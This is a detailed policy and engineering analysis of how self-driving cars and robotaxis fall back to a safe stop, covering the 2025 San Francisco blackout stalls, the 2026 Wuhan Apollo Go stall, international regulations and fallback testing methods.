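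I find the argument convincing, because a company does not control the phone masts or how many people are using them. But it is still unproven that the dedicated system would be much easier to build than a better ADS. To stop safely in roadworks, it has to recognise workers, trenches and the traffic behind, which is much of what the ADS could not do. The paper demonstrates the idea on a use case but does not settle the design of the stopping system.

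BSI Flex 1886, a British standard that the paper discusses, already calls for remotely operated vehicles to have enough self-driving ability to stop safely when the link fails. It describes a straight-line stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios". Germany's regulation on remotely driven vehicles also requires a minimal risk manoeuvre but does not specify its design.

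Some researchers propose a simpler safeguard, in which the remote driver always keeps a clear corridor ahead long enough for the car to stop in. If the car takes half a second to detect that the link is lost and then brakes at 4 m/s², the corridor must be about 13 metres long at 30 km/h and 31 metres at 50 km/h. This protects whatever is in front, but a driver behind still has to react in time.

### Staying, rejoining or limping

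Most research on minimal risk manoeuvres covers only the period until the car stops. Kröger and Brettin study what happens next, when a remote operator has to decide what to do with a private car stopped at the roadside. The operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it drive with reduced capability to a better place to stop.

The right choice depends on why the car stopped, so they first collected 27 possible reasons. Seventeen are driving failures inside the ODD, such as a lost radio link or flash ice, four are ODD limits, and six are things the designers did not take into account.

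For five of the reasons, they then drew scenario trees in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants. A scenario tree starts from one cause and branches at a series of yes-or-no questions. After a power failure, for example, the questions might be whether the reserve supply works, whether the car can reach the shoulder, and whether the operator can still connect to it. Ten questions could lead to 1,024 endings, so the participants had to make many assumptions to keep the trees manageable.

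In most cases the car could begin its manoeuvre and come to a safe stop. In some, it would have driven on in conditions that broke traffic rules or exceeded its own design limits, so Kröger and Brettin asked whether somebody should monitor such cars continuously. Many branches of the trees ended with the car back in traffic for a while, sometimes with a partly defective automated driving system. The branches have no probabilities, so the trees show what can happen but not how often.

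The table condenses their discussion of the operator's options.

| Where the car stands | After a fault | After an ODD limit or an unexpected event |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Check whether it can limp to the shoulder | Check at once, with very high priority, whether it can drive on |
| Motorway shoulder | Leave it, limp to an exit, or rejoin if that is less risky | Wait for conditions to improve, then weigh the risk of rejoining fast traffic |
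| Lane on an urban or rural road | Move it aside, unless moving adds risk | Decide whether it can move aside slowly, even outside its ODD |
| Side of an urban or rural road | Arrange recovery without great hurry | Rejoin once the cause has gone |

Moving the car can make things worse. The connection may drop partway, the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may have got used to seeing it stand still. In the earlier comparison of stops, the invented hazard figures were 0.00001 a minute in a motorway lane and 0.000001 on the shoulder. With those figures, if a recovery crew needs 40 minutes, moving to the shoulder is worthwhile as long as the move carries a risk below 0.00036. If an operator takes ten minutes to decide, a quarter of the benefit is lost.

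Sometimes staying put and moving are both unacceptably risky, and the remote operator has to choose anyway. Kröger and Brettin doubt that people will do this well, because the operator may have been idle for hours, may be looking after several cars, and depends mostly on data from the car that has just failed.

### Who may release the car

The European rules cover who must agree to a restart in more detail than how to carry it out. Kröger and Brettin summarise them as follows.

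| Rules | What has to happen before the car leaves its minimal risk condition |
|---|---|
| EU | The ADS's self-checks, an operator on board or remote, or both, confirm that the cause has gone |
| Germany | The remote operator checks the manoeuvres the ADS proposes and approves one; if the car asks, the operator has to suggest an alternative |
| Switzerland | The remote operator checks the proposed manoeuvres; if the ADS cannot move the car, only a driver on site may do so |

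The EU wording seems to allow a car to move off again on its own after a successful self-check, but ISO 23793-1 calls for human interaction before every restart.

Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rule for a car whose fault persists. Read strictly, the EU condition could keep a car with a dead backup power supply in a motorway lane because the cause of the stop remains, even though the car could easily reach the shoulder. The EU leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual.

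Requiring a person's approval for every restart is sensible for one car, but in a fleet the number of people on duty then limits how many cars can get moving again.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected up to 130,000 customers (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo ran about 1,000 robotaxis there, and 829 of them spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

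| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first signals fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests far exceed their usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and parks its cars or recalls them to depots |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

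The cars had a rule for dark signals and mostly followed it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some requested confirmation before crossing, and when too many did so at once, they waited at the junctions for a reply.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. After more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo counts 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks, and separately counts two cases in which first responders moved a car.

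Several accounts counted the 1,593 stops as separate cars. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transport authority (SFCTA), describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the actual number. Each car made about two long stops on average. Waymo adds that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a traffic jam. Even if every stop happened at a dark signal, there were still more than four successful crossings for each stop.

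The damage depended on where the cars stopped. According to SFCTA, at least three of them hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In January, a Waymo representative had described such obstruction as a "small number of instances" (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). That description is consistent with SFCTA's count but gives little sense of how serious a 40-minute ambulance delay is.

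The city could not easily get the cars moved either. Its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge of requests, which had tied up the people who could have released the cars.

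Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, points out that staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each request as a separate problem.

Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. Waymo's explanation largely supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early on, when it had far fewer cars, and had not adapted them to the size of its fleet. But the rule that made a car wait for an answer was part of the software, so I would call it a failure of both management and software.

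Waymo staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there need less confirmation at dark signals. In some cases they need none, according to a Waymo director quoted by Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. Waymo also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no figures.

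The first two changes apply only to dark traffic lights. After an earthquake, the cars might instead request help with rubble, crowds or closed bridges, and no one could resolve those requests for a whole district by marking it on a map. The phone network might also fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out cellular networks. Waymo's account does not mention this, so it is unclear how much the network failure contributed to the delays.

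### How a rare question becomes a queue

A simple model with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and ten remote assistants, and each request takes half a minute to answer. Together, the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute.

On a normal day, each car requests help once every two hours, independently of the others, which makes about seven requests a minute across the fleet. Some minutes are busier by chance, but more than 20 requests would arrive in the same minute only about once in three months.

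In a blackout, each car meets dark signals all the time and asks for help after every 15 minutes of driving. The fleet now produces 53 requests a minute. The queue cannot grow for ever, because a car that is waiting does not send new requests. It settles when the cars still driving produce exactly as many requests as the assistants can answer:

(800 − stopped cars) ÷ 15 = 20

This gives 500 stopped cars, each waiting about 25 minutes. More than 300 are already stopped after 15 minutes, so managers have little time to call in extra staff.

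| Situation | Cars stopped once the queue settles |
|---|---|
| 10 assistants, a request every 15 minutes of driving | 500 |
| 20 assistants, a request every 15 minutes of driving | 200 |
| 10 assistants, a request every hour of driving | About 7 |

In the model, doubling the staff still leaves a quarter of the fleet stopped, while cutting requests for help by three quarters leaves almost no cars stopped. Telling the cars about the blackout was therefore a better fix than hiring alone. The model understates the problem, because a car stopped at a junction also holds up other robotaxis, which may then ask for help themselves.

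In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That may be more than enough on an ordinary day. But we can't tell from the ratio whether the staff could cope with a single problem that affected many cars, because that depends on how many cars needed help at once and how long each request took to answer.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

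Three months later, there was another mass stall, this time of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan, in central China. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about cars blocking the road, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters, 2026). Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure".

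Some of the cars were stopped on ring roads among fast traffic. Their doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out, according to GDN Online. Videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). One passenger pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

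Baidu has not published the cause of the stall. A July article, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes it to lost communication between the cars and the company's cloud servers, which made the cars stop where they were. This fits the network fault that customer service described to one passenger, but it is not an official finding.

If this account is correct, the fallback was badly chosen. A working ADS inside its ODD does not need a connection to steer to the kerb, and stopping in the lane of a ring road is seldom the least risky option. More remote staff would not have helped in Wuhan, because the cars had apparently lost contact altogether, whereas in San Francisco they were waiting for staff who were too busy. In both cities, a single event stopped many cars at once because they all relied on the same remote service.

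Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan the next day. China also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months and resumed in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). Apollo Go returned to some outer districts of Wuhan around the start of August. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that users in one district completed trips while those in another waited a long time without getting a car.

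### What lists of blocked roads can show

Smaller obstructions had been happening for years. Tandon and colleagues drew their 11 incidents and complaints from news reports, a legislative hearing, a court case and city records.

- In 2023 San Francisco's transport agency complained of repeated unplanned stops in traffic lanes, which blocked buses, light rail and streetcars.
- In the same year, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not clear the road.
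- During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.
- In March 2026 a robotaxi in Austin obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, until a first responder moved it by hand.

The Austin weather stops show that a "shoulder" may not be a suitable place to stop. The cars left the lane, or tried to, as a fallback requires, but the places they chose were too small or too important to other traffic. Kröger and Brettin add that, for fleets, there may not be enough shoulder for several cars at once.

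Tandon and colleagues' list shows that these failures happen and roughly how. It gives no rates, because it does not record how many miles the cars drove or how often they stopped without causing a problem. The entries also vary in kind, from a delivery robot that held up a fire engine to a car that drove at night without headlights. People report a blocked ambulance far more readily than a blocked side street, and some of the records come from San Francisco, whose complaints formed part of its opposition to the companies' expansion. In its *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter* (2023), SFMTA objected to an application that would have allowed a fleet of unlimited size on more than 95% of the city's road miles.

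The crash figures account for the amount of driving. Waymo told the city in March that its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compiles data from the state regulator, gives 7.1 collisions per 100,000 Waymo trips in the last quarter of 2025. That figure covers collisions generally and has no human comparison, so it can't be used to check the 88% claim.

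Crash rates include a bad stop only if someone hits the stopped car, so they leave out the ambulance that was delayed by 40 minutes in San Francisco. Waymo's cars may well injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still block emergency vehicles more often. Finding out whether they block them more often would require counting obstructions per mile for both, since human drivers also double-park and break down.

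Part of that count exists because California requires robotaxi companies to report stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without help. Waymo treats its quarterly figures as confidential but made an exception for the blackout. If all 829 cars had been on the road for the full 11 hours, they would have averaged one such stop per car every 5.7 hours. Many were on the road for less time, so the true rate was higher. Nobody outside the company and its regulator can say how much worse than usual that was without the figure for an ordinary Saturday.

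## Fallback requirements in standards and law

A robotaxi that waits for an answer at a dark junction keeps its passenger fairly safe but blocks other road users. Whether that is good enough depends on how safe the end state of a fallback must be, which most rules specify only in general terms. SAE J3016, for instance, requires only that a minimal risk condition reduce the risk of a crash, and doesn't specify by how much.

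### Smith's case for a floor

Bryant Walker Smith wants J3016 to set a minimum. His essay for Stanford CIS splits the term in two.

- The **attainable** minimal risk condition is the state a car can reach given the limits of its ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings.
- The **expected** minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. Weaknesses in the ADS are no excuse.

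The minimum requirement applies to the expected condition. The car must stop outside the active traffic lanes unless the surroundings or a problem in the vehicle outside the ADS prevent it. Two of Smith's example cars stop in their lanes. The one with the snapped driveshaft meets the standard, as does a car on a narrow road that a blizzard has blocked for everyone. The one that lost its sensors to a deer does not, so its ADS has failed. Smith still doesn't want a car without working sensors to try to reach the shoulder, and he doesn't think every such failure means the design was bad.

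His main argument is that the floor keeps level 3 distinct from level 4. A level 4 ADS must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If that condition is whatever the ADS can manage, any ADS that reliably brakes to a halt qualifies as level 4, even if it can stop only in its own lane, and no systems are left in level 3. With the floor, a developer that calls a system level 4 promises that it will reliably get out of the traffic. A level 3 developer makes no such promise, so the car needs a fallback user.

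The minimum also keeps a weaker design from being held to a lower standard. If two cars lose their main power supply in the same place, and only one has enough reserve power to reach the shoulder, both may have reached a minimal risk condition under J3016, but only the car on the shoulder has met expectations under Smith's proposal.

Smith concedes that it is hard to draw the line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, the part that applies the brakes on command, could belong to either. If it counts as part of the ADS, its failure does not excuse stopping in the lane. The line is even harder to draw in a robotaxi whose makers designed the vehicle and the ADS together.

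After the San Francisco blackout, Smith applied the argument to Waymo. If its cars keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition while they wait for remote assistance, he would class them as level 4. If they pause in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label, even though nobody is at the wheel.

Most of the stalled cars presumably had working sensors and steering, so many of their stops would seem to count as failures under the floor. But the floor applies only when a trip cannot or should not continue, and Waymo could reply that a car waiting for confirmation has not ended its trip, since more than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. A workable rule would therefore also need a time limit after which a pause counts as a stop. California already uses two minutes for its reports of stopped robotaxis.

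In the same comment, Smith calls the possible change from "minimal" to "mitigated" risk condition unfortunate. He doesn't explain why, but his argument suggests it is because "minimal" at least prompts a comparison with the other places where the car could have stopped, whereas almost any stop mitigates some risk.

### The case for a flexible definition

J3016 does not prescribe an end state because the best one depends on the failure, the ODD and the conditions. Stopping outside the traffic lanes is not always safer or less disruptive. The robotaxis that pulled over in bad weather in Austin and partly blocked a ramp might have met the minimum requirement to stop outside the lanes, but a car stopped in the lane of an empty residential street would not. On many city streets, parked cars fill the kerb and there is no shoulder.

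A floor could also encourage the wrong manoeuvre. In the invented example used earlier to compare stops, a car with damaged sensors had a total risk of 0.00103 if it headed for the shoulder and 0.00031 if it stopped in its lane. If a regulator counted every lane stop as a failure and every shoulder stop as a success, a developer could improve its record by letting damaged cars try for the shoulder. About 999 attempts in 1,000 would succeed, but the risk of an injury would be more than three times as high as if the cars stopped in their lanes.

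A flexible definition can also cover other harms. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) refers to the risk of "a collision or other loss", which could include an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car. Smith's minimum requirement, by contrast, concerns only where the car is stopped.

Flexibility works only if someone other than the developer can judge the ADS's choice. The minimum requirement seems more useful for judging stops afterwards than for instructing the vehicle. The ADS should always choose the option with the lowest total risk. The operator could record whether the vehicle got out of traffic and, if not, whether the ADS, the rest of the vehicle or the road prevented it. A regulator who reviewed these records alongside the crashes would notice both weak designs and reckless attempts to reach the shoulder.

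### The UN rules of June 2026

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN vehicle forum's two texts on automated driving have much the same technical content but differ in legal force. UN Regulation 185 is binding on the countries that apply it, which will probably include the EU members, Japan and South Korea, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States, China and Canada, which each decide whether to write it into national law.

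Regulation 185 is not yet in force. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The automated driving system must manage failures and the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), and bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition where necessary. A British paper filed with UNECE in September lists the reasons for bringing the vehicle to that condition: collisions, faults, leaving the ODD, failed handovers to a fallback user, and "remote termination", which means switching the automated feature off from a distance.

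Under the draft, a car must remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quoted this provision and objected that an officer may not arrive quickly. That worry is reasonable on a fast road, but such a rule would have prohibited the manoeuvre in which the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

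The regulation specifies when the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where, according to a proposed explanation summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, and it may switch on its hazard lights. The examples include stopping in the lane, pulling onto the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space.

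A car can therefore satisfy this description by stopping in a motorway lane or by finding a parking space. The rest of the regulation should keep a manufacturer from always choosing the lane, because the ADS must comply with traffic rules, avoid unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. SAE proposed a requirement closer to Smith's floor in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). After leaving its ODD, every ADS would have to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. But this wording covers only one of the causes, and "aim" leaves some room for failure.

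The UN texts call a feature that relies on a fallback user ADSF-1 and one that does not ADSF-2. An ADSF-1 feature must check that the user is awake and correctly seated. If the user is unavailable or does not respond, the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. An ADSF-2 feature can never rely on a fallback user, even if the car has a steering wheel and a licensed driver on board.

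It is less clear whether the two kinds of feature may end up in different places. SAE's proposal corrected a draft explanation that would have let ADSF-2 features meet a lower standard. The drafting group then removed another explanation of the differences because its members had not fully explored them and preferred not to speculate (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments to the handover in the autumn. According to summaries at UNECE, the ADS would go straight to a fallback stop if too little time remained for a handover, or if the user was still not suitably engaged when the time ran out. While handing over, it would reduce its control gradually and could increase it again if the car began to respond unsafely. This would help a person who has grabbed the wheel but not yet understood the traffic, a situation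 that handovers based mainly on grip and gaze handle poorly.

The regulation also prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic. A British proposal for the guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, clarifies that normal interactions, such as joining from a ramp, slowing for a traffic light or waiting to make an unprotected turn, are allowed even when others have to adjust their speed.

By that reasoning, a car may wait a few seconds at a dark signal but surely may not delay an ambulance by 40 minutes. The rule gives no figure for cases in between. It is also unclear how the rule applies to a fleet, since several hundred cars that each wait a few minutes can block a district even if no single wait is unreasonable.

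The rules deliberately omit figures. According to the forum's session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft Global Technical Regulation. Without figures, the same rules can cover a slow shuttle, a car and a lorry, but the approval authority has to decide what counts as a good enough stop, and two authorities may disagree.

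Many details were still open in late 2026. The British paper of September, three months after the vote, still listed the definition of a mitigated risk condition among its questions. Another British paper, summarised by UNECE, noted that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provisions. The guidance document should help, although it cannot add obligations. Its drafters plan a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

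### Europe, Britain, California and China

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own rules for approving fully automated vehicles, so the ADS has to perform the fallback. It must bring the vehicle to a standstill in the safest possible place, taking account of the traffic and the road, and should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². "Safest possible" is stricter than "mitigated", because an assessor can ask whether the vehicle passed a better place to stop. But "possible" still allows a badly equipped vehicle to stop somewhere worse than a well-equipped one would.

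At first, manufacturers could use this route only for small series of up to 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year. The 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, cites technical and regulatory progress that makes large-scale deployment possible. It describes automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself with no one on board, as ready for mass production. Fallback is much easier for a car moving slowly in a familiar car park than for one on a motorway.

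German law lists three triggers for a minimal risk manoeuvre: a system limit, a technical malfunction that impairs automated driving, and the limit of the approved operating area. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* argues that at the ODD boundary the law probably requires the manoeuvre rather than allowing the trip to continue with a remote operator's help. On that reading, a German robotaxi that reached roadworks outside its ODD would have to stop before anyone could guide it through.

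The German Road Traffic Act describes the end state as one that gives occupants and others the greatest possible safety, with due regard to the traffic, but does not specify where the vehicle should stop. Either the vehicle or its remote supervisor can initiate it. The vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, is generally liable for damage even when not at fault, so an injured person does not have to prove that the ADS stopped in the wrong place.

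Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an authorised vehicle's driving as a whole must be "acceptably safe" and carry an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. The Act does not specify where a vehicle must stop. It leaves the detailed requirements to regulations and a statement of safety principles. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

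The Act gives the fallback user, whom it calls the "user-in-charge", immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. This immunity generally ends when the time allowed for responding to a transition demand runs out, but the car must still cope safely if the user does nothing. A licensed operator must oversee any journey without a user-in-charge. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives itself. An insurer normally pays injured people first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

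California's Vehicle Code requires an automated car with a human operator on board to alert the operator if the automated system fails. If the operator does not or cannot take control, the car must be able to come to a complete stop. The DMV's rules require driverless cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition. Neither the code nor the rules require the car to pull onto the shoulder. The permit holder answers to the DMV, which can suspend or restrict the permit, as it has done with Cruise and Waymo. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law.

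China's new national standard, GB 44721:2026, is more detailed about the manoeuvre. According to UNECE, if the fallback user of a level 3 car fails to take over, the ADS must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and be capable of changing lanes to do so. This should rule out cars that can only stop in their own lane, although a car that can change lanes may still not find a gap. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. In January, China's delegate to the UN working party said the national rules were based on the draft Global Technical Regulation, with more detailed provisions added.

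| Rules | Who must perform the fallback | Where the vehicle may stop | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | The fallback user, if the feature relies on one, and otherwise the ADS; the ADS also acts if the user does not | No fixed place; the proposed guidance includes the lane | The manufacturer for the safety case; national law covers damage |
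| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The ADS | The safest possible place, given the traffic and the road | The manufacturer for the approval; national law covers damage |
| Germany, driverless vehicles | The ADS, on its own initiative or the remote supervisor's | Wherever gives the greatest possible safety | The keeper for damage; the manufacturer and remote supervisor have their own duties |
| Britain, 2024 Act | The user-in-charge if there is one, then the vehicle; otherwise the vehicle | No fixed place; acceptably safe and legal | The authorised company or licensed operator; the insurer pays injured people first |
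| California | The operator on board, then the vehicle; in driverless cars, the ADS | A complete stop or a minimal risk condition | The permit holder answers to the DMV |
| China, GB 44721:2026 | At level 3, the fallback user, then the ADS; at level 4, the ADS | No fixed place known; a level 3 car must be able to change lanes | Traffic and liability law, not the technical standard |
| US federal law | No rule | No rule | The manufacturer, if a dangerous fallback amounts to a safety defect |

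Apart from the missing federal rule, the rules on who has to act are mostly the same across these systems, and all of them allow a stop in a traffic lane in some circumstances. They differ more in when regulators check the fallback. European authorities review it before the vehicle goes on sale, whereas US federal regulators mostly intervene after something has gone wrong.

### No federal fallback rule in the United States

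No federal rule in the United States requires an automated vehicle to have a fallback. Inside Global Tech reported in May that no federal ADS safety rule was in force, and the adoption of the Global Technical Regulation a month later did not change this. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a national programme for reviewing and overseeing vehicles with an ADS, but withdrew it in 2026. The programme was voluntary, so it would not have required every developer to provide a fallback.

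As a party to the 1998 Agreement, the United States is expected to begin a national process for incorporating the UN text. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can also decline to do so and notify the UN forum in writing. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not incorporate the text. One obstacle is that federal vehicle standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can test its own product and certify that it complies, which is hard to do for a requirement like "avoid unreasonable disruption".

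The Alliance for Automotive Innovation made this objection at length, arguing that the draft gave no objective measure of a competent and careful driver, and no point at which a manufacturer had done "sufficient" validation. Consumer Reports (2026) also asked for objective criteria, but it wanted independent experts to check each safety case, because otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether its vehicle was safe enough. The carmakers opposed a government review before vehicles go on the road.

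Both are right that the criteria are vague. But until the objective measures exist, the carmakers' position would allow a poor fallback onto the road without anyone outside the company having assessed it.

NHTSA can still order or oversee a recall when a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk to safety, as in the Cruise and Waymo recalls. The threat of a recall gives developers a reason to design fallbacks carefully, but it works best for serious, visible failures. A car that stops in a slightly worse place than necessary a thousand times a year may never prompt an investigation.

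Much of the federal activity in 2026 has removed requirements. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) counts 14 final rules published on 3 June to delete obsolete text from the vehicle standards. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The possible chapters listed by UNECE include remote assistance, work zones, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash. Robotaxi fallbacks have failed in all of these areas. NHTSA is taking comments until at least July 2027.

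### Making a shoulder stop testable

A requirement to "stop in a safe place" can be tested only if the place, the conditions and the acceptable exceptions are defined. A shoulder stop is a good example because most of it is easy to measure. The ISO standard (2024) does not set requirements for shoulder stops, so the figures below are illustrative.

The test starts with a car travelling at 110 km/h on a dry road, in the lane beside an empty shoulder 3 metres wide, with another car two seconds behind. At a known moment, the engineers cut off the data from the forward lidar. Without these details, one manufacturer could test on an empty airfield and another in heavy traffic, and both could claim the same result.

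The tolerance for the car's final position depends on the width of the shoulder. A car 1.9 metres wide has 1.1 metres to spare on this 3.0-metre shoulder. If the rule requires half a metre between the car and the traffic lane, 0.6 metres remain, so a car that aims for the middle of the permitted space can be off by 0.3 metres on either side. On a shoulder 2.4 metres wide, the same clearance leaves no tolerance, and the rule must either accept a smaller clearance or let the car treat that shoulder as unavailable.

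The rule also needs a distance limit, or a car could pass by driving on for ten kilometres with a failed sensor. With a one-second delay, five seconds to move sideways and braking at 4 m/s² once it is on the shoulder, the car needs:

31 + 153 + 117 ≈ 300 metres

A limit of 400 metres would leave the car 100 metres, or about 3.3 seconds, to confirm that the shoulder is clear, while a limit of 320 metres would leave less than 0.7 seconds. The stricter limit could be less safe, because it would favour a car that hardly checks the shoulder before moving onto it.

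During the fallback manoeuvre, the car must not touch anything, force the following driver to brake hard, or brake harder than 4 m/s² without a reason stated in advance. At the end, it must be stationary with the parking brake and hazard lights on. It should also stay there when the engineers disconnect the main power supply, because the fallback is incomplete if the car rolls back into traffic.

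Smith's distinction becomes useful in the exceptions. The engineers can repeat the test with one change at a time, so they know why the car did not reach the shoulder.

- If a van blocks the shoulder, the car may stop in its lane or continue to a clear stretch within the distance limit. Either counts as a pass.
- If a mechanical failure leaves the car without enough speed to reach the shoulder, a controlled stop in the lane counts as a pass.
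- If the engineers also disable the radar on the shoulder side, stopping in the lane may be the correct decision. The result should still count as a failure to reach the expected end state, because the ADS lacked the sensing to get there.

The last result need not prevent approval. A regulator could cap the rate of such failures on the road and let the manufacturer decide whether to meet the cap with a second radar, more reliable parts or a smaller ODD. This would limit how often cars stop in the lane without encouraging manufacturers to design cars that cross into the shoulder when they cannot detect what is there.

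These figures make the requirement clear enough for a manufacturer to certify, which would help in the United States. But they cover only one road and one fault. As with a table of fallback rules, there are too many combinations of road and fault to list, and a manufacturer could tune its software to the few in the regulation. A sensible regulation would set a few measured tests as a minimum and require a safety case for everything else.

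Regulators need a different measure for disruption, because testing a single car on a track cannot show what happens when hundreds stop at once. They could limit how long a fleet blocks traffic, perhaps in minutes per 1,000 kilometres driven, and count any blocked emergency vehicle separately. In the San Francisco blackout, 1,593 stops of at least two minutes added up to at least 53 hours. Some of those stops had ordinary causes, so the rule would have to specify which ones to exclude.

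## How fallbacks are tested and monitored

Engineers test a fallback several times before trying it on a track, and they have to keep checking it after the car goes on sale. The loss of a forward lidar on a motorway illustrates this process, from the first analysis on paper to reports from cars in service.

Suppose a car's lidar fails while the car is travelling at 110 km/h on a dry road. When working, the lidar can detect a stationary car 150 metres ahead. The engineers assume the worst case, in which no other sensor would detect that car in time.

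### Hazard analysis

The engineers first work out what the failure could lead to and how quickly. At the moment of failure, the lidar had confirmed that the next 150 metres were clear. Braking from 110 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 117 metres. The car covers the remaining 33 metres in about 1.1 seconds, so the ADS has that long to notice the failure and start braking. Every later stage of testing can check the system against this limit.

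France's transport ministry has used a method called "globally at least equivalent". According to DGITM (2022), a directorate of the ministry, engineers using this method trace traffic hazards back to their causes, mostly malfunctions, and divide an overall safety target among the system's functions. DGITM regards driving scenarios as a complement because they address how the system performs regardless of its design. For example, the search for malfunctions would identify a lidar losing power, and the scenarios would add a car broken down just over the crest of a hill.

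Neither method finds a fault or situation that nobody thought of, so DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) stresses that experience from cars in service should feed into new scenarios. The analysis also can't show whether the car will meet the 1.1-second limit.

### Fault injection in simulation

In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce a fault and record how the system responds. In a simulator they can repeat the same scene with a different fault, or with the same fault half a second later. Testing every combination of five kinds of lidar fault, 20 moments of failure, 50 traffic scenes and four kinds of weather takes 20,000 runs. At 30 seconds each, that is about 167 hours of simulated driving, which 100 computers running in real time would finish in under two hours.

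The table shows what happens if a stationary car is 150 metres ahead when the lidar fails and the self-driving car then brakes at a steady 4 m/s².

| Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Stops 18 m short |
| 1.0 s | Stops 3 m short |
| 1.5 s | Hits the car at 36 km/h |
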